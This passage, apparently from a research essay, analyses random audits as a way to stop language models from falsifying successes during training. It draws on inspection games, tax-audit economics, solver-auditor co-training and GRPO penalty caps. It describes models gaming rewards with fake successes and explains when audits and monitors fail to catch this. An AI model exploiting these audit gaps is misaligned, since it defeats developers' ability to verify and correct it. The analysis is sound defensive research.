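Auditing costs more while the model still cheats. If it reports all 600 of its failures as successes, there are 1,000 claimed successes, and checking a quarter of them costs \$12,500. The cost falls as the model stops falsifying, but the auditor also finds fewer false reports, which makes it tempting to stop auditing.

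Many tasks have graded scores rather than a simple pass or fail. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study claims for benefits and loans, where the applicant may exaggerate. If a claim of level $k$ pays $\text{pay}(k)$ and a caught liar loses $\text{pen}(k)$, the audit rate that holds the average payoff from lying down to $u$ is

$$p_k = \frac{\text{pay}(k)-u}{\text{pen}(k)}$$

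In training, we can measure rewards relative to the reward for an honest failure and set $u$ to zero. The loss $\text{pen}(k)$ is then the gain plus the penalty, $R+L$, and the formula becomes the deterrence condition. With a penalty of 3 points, the required audit rate is 25% for a score worth 1 point more than a failure, 40% for 2 points more, and 50% for 3 points more. An auditor who applied the 50% rate to every score would waste audits on small claims.

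Das and colleagues assume that audits are always right and that the auditor can commit. They also assume that agents settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the auditor, whereas most of this literature assumes that an agent who gains equally from lying and honesty will be honest. In one of their examples, an applicant entitled to 1 unit can claim 2, and a caught liar loses 4. At an audit rate of exactly 25%, lying and honesty both yield 1 on average, so all the low applicants may lie, and the auditor's payoff can fall to 0.25. Just above that rate, everyone is honest and the payoff is almost 1.9. This example therefore has no best audit rate, because any rate above 25% can be improved by moving it closer to 25%.

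At the break-even rate, falsified successes and honest failures earn the same average reward, so training does not push the model towards honesty either. The developer in the \$5,000 example should therefore audit somewhat more than a quarter of the claims. Auditing 30% would cost \$6,000 and make falsifying lose $0.2R$ on average.

Other developers may have a fixed number of audits rather than a price for each one, for example because their engineers can review only so many episodes a week. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) analyses an auditor who can check at most $k$ of $n$ agents. Each agent wants as much as possible of some good, such as permits to emit carbon, and the auditor wants to give each agent the amount that suits its true circumstances. An agent who asks for less than a cutoff receives a basic amount with no risk of an audit.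 The auditor chooses at random whom to check among those who ask for more, and is more likely to check larger requests.

An honest agent in the pool receives the full request if audited and less if not, so, as in Border and Sobel's scheme, an honest agent benefits from being audited. A liar who is audited receives nothing, the harshest punishment the model allows. Under the best scheme, all lies are equally unattractive. If one lie were less attractive than the others, the auditor could check that claim less often, or reduce its unaudited amount by less, without tempting anyone to lie. Brzustowski and Erlanson acknowledge that equally honest agents end up with different amounts, which may seem unfair.

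### Honest grades with as few audits as possible

A teacher grading a take-home exam may insist on treating honest students equally. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) considers students who report their own scores and can cheat freely. The teacher can have some of them retake the exam under supervision. Each student has a competence $t$ between 0 and 1, and the teacher wants to give a grade as close to $t$ as possible. In the main model, a supervised exam reveals $t$ exactly.

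The teacher's scheme must meet three conditions. Honesty must be a best choice for every student, whatever the others do. An honest student must never receive a grade below $t$. No grade, even for a proven cheat, may fall below $-\xi$, where $\xi$ is zero or a modest positive number. The last condition rules out enormous penalties for rare failures.

Meir and colleagues propose a scheme with a single adjustable cutoff, $\gamma$. A student who reports $\gamma$ or less receives the grade $\gamma$ with no check. A student who reports a higher score $t$ receives that grade unless a check disproves it, and the chance of a check is

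$$q(t) = \frac{t-\gamma}{t+\xi}$$

A student caught cheating receives $-\xi$. With a cutoff of 0.5 and no negative grades ($\xi = 0$), a report of 0.8 is checked 37.5% of the time. A weak student who falsely reports 0.8 therefore has a 62.5% chance of receiving 0.8 and otherwise gets zero. That averages 0.5, the same grade the student would get for certain by admitting a low score. If the lowest possible grade is −1 instead of 0, the chance of a check falls to about 17%.

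The main theorem establishes that no scheme can improve on this family. For any scheme that meets the three conditions, some choice of $\gamma$ does at least as well on both the number of checks and the generosity of the grades, whatever the distribution of competence. If a fraction $P(t)$ of students have competence $t$, the share of students the teacher must check and the average excess in their grades are

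$$\text{checks} = \sum_{t>\gamma} P(t)\,\frac{t-\gamma}{t+\xi}, \qquad \text{excess} = \sum_{t\leq\gamma} P(t)\,(\gamma - t)$$

A higher cutoff means fewer checks and more undeserved marks for weak students. If some students have zero competence and negative grades are impossible, the teacher can avoid all undeserved marks only by checking everyone who claims more than zero.

If grades follow the real distribution of scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, and can't be negative, checking 20% of students keeps the average excess below 5% of the grade. Meir and colleagues also apply the scheme to American income tax in 2013, treating the share of income that a taxpayer keeps as the grade. Auditing 30% of taxpayers would give everyone the right tax bill if cheats had their income confiscated. Capping the top tax rate at 25% would reduce the share audited to 14.6%, with an average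 error of 0.003. These figures were calculated from the formulas, not measured in experiments with students or taxpayers.

A pass-or-fail training task is the special case where competence is either 0 or 1. With $\gamma = 0$ and $\xi = L/R$, the audit rate for a claimed success is $1/(1+\xi)$, or $R/(R+L)$, the same rate as in the deterrence condition. The theorem therefore shows that a developer can't go below this rate without giving something up. One option is to reward honest failure more. With $L = R$, a cutoff of 0.2 lowers the required rate from 50% to 40%. In the LeetCode environment this would raise the reward for an honest failure from 0.5 to 1.1, and so reduce what the model gains by really solving a problem. The scheme with rewards of 1 and 9 points needs fewer audits because it under-rewards honest successes that nobody checks, which Meir and colleagues' second condition forbids.

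A developer will rarely know in advance how many episodes truly succeed. In the exam, the teacher can set each student's cutoff by estimating the distribution of competence from the other students' reports, so no student can influence their own cutoff. With $n$ students, the average excess is at most $1/n$ above the target, and the scheme needs no extra checks.

Errors in the check do more damage. Suppose a supervised exam gives a score that is right on average but varies with luck. A low score then never proves that a student cheated, so heavy penalties would also hit honest students who had a bad day. One scheme that still works checks each student with a probability equal to the reported score. An unchecked student receives the report plus 0.25, and a checked student receives twice the supervised score minus 0.75. If competence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the teacher checks half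 the students and grades them too generously by one twelfth on average. This scheme needs negative grades. Meir and colleagues conjecture that without them, no scheme beats a mixture of checking everyone and giving everyone full marks. These results assume that the errors average out and that students can't profit by influencing them, but a model can profit if it discovers which false results an auditor tends to accept.

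## When the auditor must also have a reason to audit

Border and Sobel's tax collector keeps to the announced audit scheme even though nobody lies under it and every audit confirms an honest report. A real auditor would be tempted to stop, because audits cost money and the last hundred found nothing. But once the auditor stops, cheating becomes worthwhile again. Commitment is the ability to fix an audit rate in advance and keep to it, and the results of deterrence theory change without it.

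### The inspection game

Game theorists call this an inspection game. Suppose a model faces a problem it can't solve. It can fail honestly or falsify a success, and an auditor decides whether to check the episode without knowing which it did. An uncaught falsification earns the model 3 points more than an honest failure, as in the LeetCode environment. In this example, a caught one loses the model 3 points. An audit costs \$50, and an uncaught falsification does \$200 of damage. Each cell shows the model's reward, then the auditor's loss.

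| | Auditor checks | Auditor doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| **Model falsifies** | −3, \$50 | +3, \$200 |
| **Model fails honestly** | 0, \$50 | 0, nothing |

In every cell, one side would do better by switching. If the auditor always checks, the model should be honest. If the model is always honest, the auditor should save the \$50. If the auditor never checks, the model should falsify, and then the auditor should check.

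The only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side would gain by abandoning alone, is for both to choose at random. The audit rate $p$ has to make the model indifferent between its options, and the falsification rate $x$ has to do the same for the auditor:

$$3(1-p) - 3p = 0, \qquad 50 = 200\,x$$

So the auditor checks half of the episodes and the model falsifies a quarter of them. If $c$ is the cost of an audit and $h$ the harm from an uncaught falsification, the general solution is

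$$p^* = \frac{R}{R+L}, \qquad x^* = \frac{c}{h}$$

The audit rate is the break-even rate from the deterrence condition, while the falsification rate depends only on the auditor's costs. Raising the penalty from 3 points to 27 therefore lowers the audit rate from 50% to 10% but doesn't change how often the model falsifies. If the model falsified less often, audits would be less worthwhile, and the auditor would cut them until falsifying became worthwhile again.

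In equilibrium, the auditor loses an average of \$50 per episode at either penalty, the same as the cost of auditing everything. At the lower penalty, an auditor who could commit to checking 51% of episodes would make falsifying unprofitable, at a cost of \$25.50 per episode. At the higher penalty, checking 11% would be enough and would cost \$5.50 per episode. A heavier penalty therefore reduces the auditor's losses only if the auditor can commit. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) uses the term "leader" for an inspector who announces a strategy and commits to it.

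Tsebelis (1990) concluded that, under a wide range of conditions, more severe penalties have no effect on crime at equilibrium. Becker missed this because his model treats the chance of being caught as a number that the state sets. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) calls Tsebelis's conclusion misleading, particularly for tax evasion, because the two sides' payoffs are not independent. A fine, for instance, is a loss to the evader and income to the treasury. In the laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues review, heavier punishment leads inspectors to inspect less, as predicted, but offenders respond to it more than the equilibrium allows.

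Commitment also has a disadvantage, because the auditor can't respond to what offenders do. Leshem and Tabbach, in *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, compare the two approaches when enforcement can repair the harm from a violation. In that case, an enforcer who lets the offender move first can match the level of enforcement to the violations that occurred.

### A tax authority that cannot make promises

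Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *The Tax Compliance Game*, applied this reasoning to income tax. They objected to models in which the tax authority announces an audit policy before it receives any returns. Once the returns are in, the authority would rather depart from that policy, and taxpayers who expect this will treat such announcements as "empty threats". In their model, the IRS decides whom to audit only after reading the returns.

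Taxpayers have either a high or a low income. Some always report honestly, and the rest, a share $s$, are strategic and cheat if it pays. A fraction $q$ of all taxpayers have high incomes, and they owe $D$ more in tax than the others. An audit costs $c$ and always reveals the truth, and a caught evader pays the missing tax plus a fine $F$. The IRS wants as much revenue as possible, including fines, after paying for audits. If taxpayers are indifferent to risk, the equilibrium audit rate for low reports and the rate at which strategic high earners evade are

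$$p^* = \frac{D}{D+F}, \qquad \alpha^* = \frac{(1-q)\,c}{s\,q\,(D+F-c)}$$

Suppose half of taxpayers have high incomes, 40% are strategic, high earners owe \$10,000 more in tax than low earners, and an audit costs \$2,000. With a fine of \$5,000, the IRS audits 67% of low reports and 38% of strategic high earners evade. Doubling the fine lowers these figures to 50% and 28%. The fine reduces evasion here, contrary to Tsebelis's result, because it makes each successful audit more profitable for the IRS. Graetz and colleagues also consider an agency that cares only about how much hidden income it finds. For that agency, fines change the audit rate but not evasion. The same applies to a developer, because it gains no revenue from the points it deducts from a model.

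More expensive audits lead to more evasion but leave the audit rate for each low report unchanged. Evasion rises just enough to make the average audit worth its higher cost. The number of strategic taxpayers doesn't affect total evasion, as long as there are enough of them. If their share doubles from 40% to 80%, each evades half as often. But in the example with the larger fine, if their share falls below about 11%, audits find too little to cover their cost, so the IRS never audits and every strategic high earner evades.

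Limited budgets make this worse. Graetz and colleagues describe a congestion effect, in which each evader is safer when others evade too, because the same number of audits is spread over more low reports. The same happens in training. In the earlier example of 1,000 episodes with 400 real successes and a penalty of $3R$, the break-even audit rate is 25%. A fixed budget of 120 audits covers 30% of the claims if the model is honest, which is enough to keep it honest. If the model already falsifies all 600 failures, the same budget covers only 12% of the claims. Falsifying then has a higher expected reward than admitting failure, so the audits won't make the model stop.

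If the IRS has to choose its audits after seeing the returns, and its budget is too small to audit at the break-even rate, all strategic high earners evade. Graetz and colleagues think this extreme result arises mainly because the model allows only two levels of income. With a continuous range of incomes, a tight budget increases evasion but does not eliminate compliance. However, many training tasks have only two outcomes, so the extreme case may be more relevant to them.

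One solution is to delegate auditing to someone with different incentives. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, consider a government that can make binding promises only about the totals of its audit policy, since outsiders can't verify how it allocates individual audits. They show that it can do as well as a government that can commit to its whole policy by putting a manager in charge of audits and basing the manager's reward on those totals. The reward must be chosen carefully, because an auditor paid only for catching cheats earns nothing once deterrence succeeds.

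### Training the auditor as well

Agarwal and colleagues train two language models together, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to challenge the answers. A challenge triggers an external procedure that settles who was right. The solver's incentive to behave well is the deterrence margin given earlier, $I_1 = p\,(r_A - r_M) - \Omega$, except that $p$ is now the auditor's own choice. The auditor earns $s_{\text{catch}}$ for a successful challenge, loses $s_{\text{fp}}$ for challenging a good answer and pays $s_{\text{audit}}$ for each challenge. If the external verdict is always right and the solver behaves well with probability $a$, the auditor's margin is

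$$I_2 = (1-a)\,s_{\text{catch}} - a\,s_{\text{fp}} - s_{\text{audit}}$$

Training makes audits more frequent when $I_2$ is positive and rarer when it is negative. Setting both margins to zero gives the equilibrium:

$$p^* = \frac{\Omega}{r_A - r_M}, \qquad a^* = \frac{s_{\text{catch}} - s_{\text{audit}}}{s_{\text{catch}} + s_{\text{fp}}}$$

The solver's penalty affects only the audit rate, and the auditor's rewards alone determine how well the solver behaves. Agarwal and colleagues call this the "paradox of penalties" and credit it to the older literature on inspection games.

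A developer could try to improve the solver's behaviour by raising the auditor's reward for a catch. If the auditor loses 0.1 for every challenge and another 0.5 when the challenge is false, a reward of 1 per catch makes the solver behave well 60% of the time. Raising that to 99% would take a reward of 59.5, because catches would be so rare that each would need a large reward to give the auditor a reason to keep checking.

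Even then, ordinary training may not settle at the equilibrium. Suppose audits are slightly too frequent. The solver's behaviour improves, which makes audits less rewarding, so the auditor challenges less often. The audit rate falls past the break-even point, the solver's behaviour gets worse, and audits become rewarding again. Near the equilibrium, if $u$ and $v$ are the deviations in good behaviour and in the audit rate, the simplest version of these dynamics is

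$$\frac{du}{dt} = k_1 v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -k_2 u$$

with $k_1$ and $k_2$ positive. The two rates circle the equilibrium without getting closer to it. With updates of finite size, as in real training, the circles grow wider. Agarwal and colleagues cite a more general result that a broad family of learning rules can't make a mixed equilibrium like this one both stable and attracting, so they judge the scheme by what the trained models do.

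### Rewards that keep changing

Their proposal is to let a third component, the controller, adjust the rewards during training. It chooses from eight reward profiles. One raises the solver's penalty for a caught error from 1 to 1.8, for example, and another raises the auditor's reward for a catch from 1 to 1.7 and penalises missed bugs more heavily. The controller works in rounds:

1. It picks a profile.
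2. The solver trains for 75 steps while the auditor stays fixed, and then the auditor trains for 75 steps while the solver stays fixed.
3. Both models attempt a fresh set of problems, and the controller scores the results by what the developer wants. Correct answers score highest, caught errors and admissions of ignorance earn something, and uncaught errors lose heavily.
4. The controller updates its estimate of that profile's value, giving recent rounds more weight, and picks again.

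The controller chooses a profile by Thompson sampling. It draws a random score for each profile, centred on the profile's estimated value, and picks the profile with the highest score. The scores are more widely spread for profiles it has tried less. This favours profiles that have worked well while still testing the others. The models need time to adapt between changes. In a comparison with about the same amount of training, 40 long rounds gave better results than 160 short ones.

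Agarwal and colleagues tested this on programming problems with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct in both roles. The solver writes a program or abstains. The auditor reads the program and writes one line of test code that should fail if there is a bug, or it abstains too. They count a hallucination whenever the solver submits a wrong program, as a share of all its responses. Before training the rate was 61.9% on 200 held-out problems, with eight attempts at each. After 80 rounds it was:

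| Training method | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Solver and auditor, with the controller | 28.6% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Solver alone, with the same total number of training steps | 62.2% |

The controller's result was 52% lower than the best alternative's. On 400 problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the rate was 56.75%, which is 32% lower than the 84% for the fixed rewards of 0 or 1.

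Much of the improvement came from the solver abstaining more often. It showed some judgement about which problems to skip. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer every held-out problem, it failed on 86% of those it would have skipped, compared with 58% of all problems. But on LiveCodeBench it solved fewer problems overall than the model trained with rewards of 0 or 1, and by the developer's own scoring it did worse than the untrained model. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver's balance between answering and abstaining, which no longer suited the harder problems. A low hallucination rate can also be meaningless by itself. When the researchers trained a solver alone and gave it 0.1 points for abstaining, its hallucination rate fell to 1% because it abstained 97.5% of the time.

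The run with fixed default rewards shows the commitment problem in practice. The solver improved at first, and then the auditor almost stopped writing tests, abstaining 99.7% of the time by round 46. Abstaining was the safe choice because the auditor lost nothing by abstaining on a faulty program, 0.15 points by writing a test that missed the bug, and 2 points by writing an invalid test. Once the auditor had almost stopped testing, a wrong program earned the solver 0.1 points, the same as abstaining, and a lucky guess earned 1, so the solver had no reason to abstain. In theory, the remaining errors should have led the auditor to start testing again. They didn't, probably because an auditor that nearly always abstains gives GRPO few differing responses to compare.

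Each method had only one training run, so some of the difference could be luck. The experiment also doesn't show how few audits are enough, because the real tests graded every program the solver submitted. Unlike a falsified success in the LeetCode environment, an uncaught error never earned the reward for a correct answer.

The controller's contribution is also uncertain. Its final estimates for the eight profiles ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278, and the default profile ranked third. When Elad Hazan, a co-author, presented the work online, a reader asked whether a fixed average of the profiles might do just as well. Hazan agreed that this was worth testing but said a developer would still need the controller to find the average.

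### The need for a final verdict

The same reader raised a more basic objection. Many alignment methods work well if a developer can assume a perfect procedure that uses moderate resources to decide who was right. The harder problem is getting good behaviour where nobody can check, which depends on how the model generalises from the cases that were checked. Hazan answered that the paper doesn't dismiss other approaches, and that interaction between models provides a training signal that developers have not yet used. This answer defends the method's usefulness but still assumes a perfect procedure. The experiment relies on that assumption twice, because the real tests determine both the models' rewards and the scores that guide the controller.

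The paper extends the theory to verdicts that are sometimes wrong. Both kinds of error weaken deterrence, as in Polinsky and Shavell's model of courts. If the procedure rejects 80% of bad answers and 10% of good ones, a required audit rate of 50% rises to 71%. False alarms also give the auditor an incentive to challenge good answers, since it can be rewarded for doing so. If the reward for a catch is large enough, the auditor challenges everything, which keeps the solver honest but saves no audits. The theory treats the error rates as constants, though Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they can drift as the models adapt.

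They also propose a safeguard against a silent auditor, which was not part of the experiment. A judge reviews every answer that the auditor flags, plus a random fraction $\rho$ of the rest, and the solver and the auditor are both penalized for a missed error. Neither model can predict which unflagged answers the judge will review, and the auditor can no longer reduce the chance of review to zero by staying silent. However, $\rho$ and the penalty must still be large enough to outweigh the gain from a bad answer.

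### Who sets the budget

The random review works because a program carries it out. Code that audits 30% of claimed successes will still do so after ten thousand of them have proved genuine. So a developer can have the commitment that Graetz and colleagues thought a tax authority lacked, which makes the optimal schemes of Townsend or Border and Sobel more realistic for developers than for governments. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A new paper on the economics of AI alignment* (2024), Eric Olav Chen, Alexis Ghersengorin and Sami Petersen find that a developer who commits to a scheme for testing an AI system before release can screen out a misaligned system and also discipline its behaviour after release. Without commitment, testing helps only if the system has imperfect recall.

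A person decides how many audits the program runs. If each audit takes an engineer an hour, a manager will eventually notice that the engineers keep confirming honest work, and may cut the audit rate from 30% to 10%. With a penalty of $3R$, the average payoff from falsifying then rises from $-0.2R$ to $0.6R$.

Cutting audits will probably look like a success at first. A model that has almost stopped falsifying must happen to do it again before training can reinforce it, whereas a taxpayer who hears that audits have become rarer can start cheating on the next return. In the meantime, the developer saves money and sees no harm. When falsification returns, the measured reward rises, and the remaining audits are less likely to catch the change early.

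A developer can make such cuts harder by paying for a whole run's audits in advance, or by having the program stop training when the audits fall behind. The developer can also plant false successes among the episodes that auditors review. As Agarwal and colleagues note, the economist David Rahman showed that occasionally staging violations can keep a monitor honest. Planted cases would also let the manager judge the audits when the model is behaving well. If the engineers catch 19 of 20 planted cases, a month without real findings is evidence that the model is honest, rather than that the engineers have stopped looking.

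## What audits add to a training signal: information, correction and noise

When a program keeps to a fixed audit rate, past audits influence a model by selecting which behaviours gradient training reinforces. The model need not know that audits exist, whereas taxpayers change their behaviour because they anticipate being audited.

Secret audits therefore work as well as public ones, and announcing more audits has no effect until the extra audits catch something. (A model that can read about its own training might also reason about audits, and then expecting an audit would affect its behaviour too.) Audits change only the behaviour they catch and whatever else depends on the same parameters.

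### How selection favours falsified successes

Honest and falsified successes earn the same reward, but training can still favour one of them. Moya and colleagues give a small example with one problem and three possible answers: an honest success, a falsified success and a failure. If training follows the gradient of $J = p_G + p_H$, the probability that the measurement accepts an answer, the balance between the two successes changes at the rate

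$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = (1-J)\,(p_H-p_G)$$

Whichever way of succeeding is already more common becomes more dominant. A model that starts with a 20% chance of falsifying and a 10% chance of solving the problem honestly will drift towards falsifying.

In a real network, different answers share parameters, so the geometry matters too. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of honest successes, falsified successes and failures. Each points in the direction that makes its kind of answer more likely. If $\phi$ is the false share of accepted answers, Moya and colleagues show that this share grows when

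$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N) \;+\; \phi\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2 \;>\; 0$$

The term with $\phi$ is never negative. It arises because falsified successes contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the rewarded answers. The other term can have either sign. It is positive when the changes that turn failures into honest successes favour falsified successes even more, and negative when learning to do the task makes the model falsify less. Under the same rewards, a model may therefore improve honestly if it begins with few falsifications but get worse if it begins with many.

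The reward curve doesn't distinguish these cases. Suppose the acceptance rate rises from 60% to 70% while the share of accepted answers that are false rises from 20% to 40%. The measured reward improves, but the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 48% to 42%.

### Why the training record is not enough

Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can reliably detect falsified successes from the training record alone. They define the record to include every prompt, answer and reward, along with the model's parameters and gradients.

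The proof compares two possible worlds with the same measurement, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are false. Training starts from the same model and uses the same random draws in both worlds, so at every step the model gives the same answer to the same prompt, receives the same reward and undergoes the same update. The two training records are therefore identical. Any alarm computed from the record goes off equally often in both worlds, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

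Knowing that some answers are false doesn't identify them. If we label each accepted answer as correct or false and then swap all the labels, both labellings fit the record. A monitor's verdict on any given answer is wrong under one of them, so its error rate must be at least 50% under one of the two labellings. Any automatic correction that relies only on the record has the same problem, because an update that makes falsified successes rarer under one labelling makes honest successes rarer under the other.

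This limit applies to a common safeguard, a penalty on drifting away from the starting model, with drift measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $K$. The probability of falsifying can differ from its starting value by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, so a divergence of 0.02 allows a change of up to 10 percentage points. The penalty therefore limits the damage, but it does not favour honest work. If the model has become more honest than it was at the start, the penalty pulls it back towards falsifying.

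The theorems rule out a guarantee that holds for every possible labelling, but real tasks exclude many labellings. A programmer who sees that an answer defines its own `run_tests()` has good reason to suspect it. But that suspicion comes from knowledge of the task that the reward does not contain. The result is nearly a tautology, since a reward can't be used to distinguish two things that it scores the same. It is still useful because it shows that longer logs and cleverer statistics on the same reward cannot replace an outside check.

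An earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), studies the problem from the side of an agent whose observed reward may differ from the true one in some states. In one example, a house robot gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. If any pattern of corruption is possible, the robot has no way to determine whether the false reward comes from showering or from baking cakes. The paper measures performance by regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with one given the true reward function. Everitt and colleagues prove that when any pattern of corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the greatest regret possible.

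They also studied an agent that treats the observed reward as evidence about the true reward, as Christiano proposed. This agent can fail as badly as an ordinary one if it can learn about each state only while it is in that state, because nothing contradicts a corrupt reading. Their solution, decoupled feedback, lets the agent learn about a state while it is in a different one. For example, a supervisor might carefully evaluate the shower episode once the robot is back in the laboratory. Average regret falls to zero in the long run if at most $q$ states are corrupt and the agent can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states.

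A random audit is feedback of this kind, as long as whatever corrupted the measurement cannot also corrupt the audit. Everitt and colleagues found that an agent can get some protection without such feedback by choosing at random among many high-reward states instead of seeking the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high true rewards are plentiful, the agent's average regret is at most about 6.2% of the maximum reward. This method also needs outside knowledge, namely a limit on how many states are corrupt.

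### Correcting for the episodes nobody checked

Once a developer has some audits, they can use them to correct the reward for the whole run. The method comes from survey sampling, where Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson described it in 1952. Let $m$ be the reward that the cheap measurement gives, and $v$ the reward that an audit would give. Let $A$ be 1 if the episode is audited and 0 if not. The corrected reward is

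$$r = m + \frac{A}{p}\,(v-m)$$

Since $A$ equals 1 with probability $p$, the average of $A/p$ is 1 and the average of $r$ is $v$. On average, the reward is the same as if the developer had audited everything, at any audit rate above zero. The cost is noise. The variance of $A$ is $p(1-p)$, so

$$\text{Var}(r) = \frac{p(1-p)}{p^2}\,(v-m)^2 = \frac{1-p}{p}\,(v-m)^2$$

At an audit rate of 1%, the correction for a caught error is multiplied by 100, and the variance of the reward is 99 times the squared error. In the LeetCode environment, a falsified success has $m = 3.5$ and $v = 0.5$, so it earns 3.5 points 99% of the time and −296.5 points the other 1%. The average is 0.5, equal to $v$, but the standard deviation is about 30 points, ten times what the model gains from an uncaught falsification.

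The figure of −296.5 is also the reward at which a 1% audit rate just removes the gain from falsifying. The penalty $L$ that makes $(1-p)R - pL$ equal to zero is $R(1-p)/p$, which is what dividing by the audit rate produces. The correction that makes the estimate unbiased is therefore also the smallest penalty that deters falsifying.

| Audit rate | Factor on a caught error | Variance, as a multiple of the squared error | Standard deviation in LeetCode | Falsified successes needed for a 10% standard error |
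|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 3 points | 100 |
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 9 points | 900 |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 30 points | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 999 | 95 points | 99,900 |

The last column gives the number of falsified successes the developer must average over to bring the typical error in the correction down to 10%. In every row, audits would catch between 50 and 100 of them. Precision therefore depends mostly on how many falsifications the audits catch, and with a lower audit rate the developer must wait longer to catch that many.

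The correction works only if every accepted answer has a known, nonzero chance of being audited. If engineers never audit answers in a programming language they can't read, falsified successes in that language keep their full reward. Mistakes in $v$ also carry over into the average, however many audits there are.

Noise arises only where the audit disagrees with the measurement. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) uses the same formula to estimate an average from many predictions and a few true labels. It recommends checking each case with a probability proportional to the expected size of its error. In experiments on opinion surveys, census records and protein data, this could save over 80% of the labels that classical methods need. The same idea favours auditing suspicious episodes more often, provided the developer divides each correction by that episode's own audit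 rate.

A developer can also give the cheap measurement only partial weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes an estimator that multiplies the cheap signal by a factor $\lambda$. Applied to rewards, it gives

$$r = \lambda m + \frac{A}{p}\,(v-\lambda m)$$

which still averages $v$ for any fixed $\lambda$. If rewards are measured from that of an honest failure, so that a pass is worth 3 points, setting $\lambda$ to one third and auditing 25% of passes gives 1 point for an unaudited pass, 9 for a confirmed one and −3 for a disproved one. These are the rewards in the rebate scheme derived from Border and Sobel. With $\lambda = 0$, only audited episodes earn anything, as in Christiano's proposal.

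The quietest choice depends on how honest the model already is. If a share $h$ of claimed successes is honest, the noise from auditing is proportional to

$$h(1-\lambda)^2 + (1-h)\lambda^2$$

and is smallest when $\lambda = h$. With three quarters of the claims honest, the sum is 0.19 at the best setting, 0.25 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.75 at $\lambda = 0$. Ignoring the measurement would then be expensive, but if most claims were false it would be better than trusting them.

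In practice the developer has to estimate $\lambda$ from a few audits, which adds error. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, proved that an estimator that tunes $\lambda$ this way beats using the true labels alone only if the correlation between the proxy signal and the truth exceeds a level that depends on the number of labels.

### Correcting the update instead of the reward

Moya and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and use audits to correct the direction of the update. For each audited falsification, they take the gradient that would make that answer more likely and divide it by the audit rate. Averaging the results over all answers gives an unbiased estimate of $h_H$, the direction in which falsification increases fastest.

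Simply moving the model the other way could also suppress honest work, because honest and falsified answers often have much in common. They therefore keep only $h_\perp$, the part of $h_H$ at right angles to the reward gradient $g$, and subtract it with some strength $\beta$:

$$\text{update direction} = g - \beta\,h_\perp$$

Because the correction is at right angles to $g$, it doesn't change how fast the acceptance rate is rising at that moment. Any probability it takes from falsified successes must then go to honest ones. Falsification becomes less common if

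$$\beta\,\lVert h_\perp\rVert^2 \;>\; h_H\cdot g$$

The right side is the rate at which the ordinary reward would increase falsification. If the reward keeps favoring falsification, the false share may not fall to zero. The theorem bounds it by a term that decays from its starting value plus a residual term that shrinks as the correction gets stronger.

This condition fails when falsification increases in exactly the direction that raises the reward, because $h_\perp$ is then zero and there is nothing to subtract. If the audits miss some kinds of falsification, the correction for the kinds they catch must also reduce the others. The theorem also assumes exact gradients, correct audit verdicts and a measurement that never rejects a correct answer. At a low audit rate, the estimated direction is right on average, but the correction from a single batch can increase falsification.

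### What group-relative training does to a penalty

A reward in GRPO affects the model only through the advantage, which is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues for dropping the division because it gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always solves or almost always fails. In a group of eight with one success, the division multiplies differences in reward by about 2.8, compared with 1.9 in an evenly split group. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that the evenly split problems provide the most information.

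Li and colleagues prove that, without the division, the average update depends only on each falsified answer's probability of being audited multiplied by the change in reward if the audit catches it. Lowering the reward by 6 points in half of the cases therefore has the same average effect as lowering it by 30 points in a tenth of them, which is Becker's exchange of frequency for severity. Whether the developer audits whole groups or single answers affects the noise but not the average.

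The division changes this, because an extreme reward also inflates the standard deviation. Li and colleagues show that in a group of $K$ answers no advantage can be larger, in either direction, than

$$\frac{K-1}{\sqrt{K}}$$

which is 3.75 for a group of 16. Suppose one answer in such a group is a falsified success and the other fifteen are honest failures. If no audit catches it, its advantage is +3.75. If an audit catches it and its reward falls below that of a failure, its advantage is −3.75, whether the new reward is −2.5 or −296.5. The average advantage is $(1-2p)\times 3.75$, so the developer has to audit at least half of these answers however severe the nominal penalty.

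Economists would call this limited liability. A tax collector who can take no more than a liar's wealth has to audit more often than one who can threaten any fine, and so does a developer whose algorithm caps the penalty. Larger groups don't help, because the cap and the advantage of a lone uncaught falsification rise by the same amount. Unlike a taxpayer's wealth, the cap is set by a line of code that the developer can remove. Removing it restores the full penalty and the full noise, although most training programs also limit the size of each gradient.

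The cap especially harms the inverse-probability correction. Li and colleagues give an example from Countdown-Code, an environment where the model solves arithmetic puzzles and can cheat by altering the target number. In a group of eight answers, four are falsified and earn the passing reward of 1.2, and four are honest failures that earn 0.2. The audit rate is 28%. If an audit catches one falsification, its corrected reward is −5.94 and its advantage is −2.42. The three uncaught falsifications each get an advantage of +0.59, more than the +0.17 for each honest failure.

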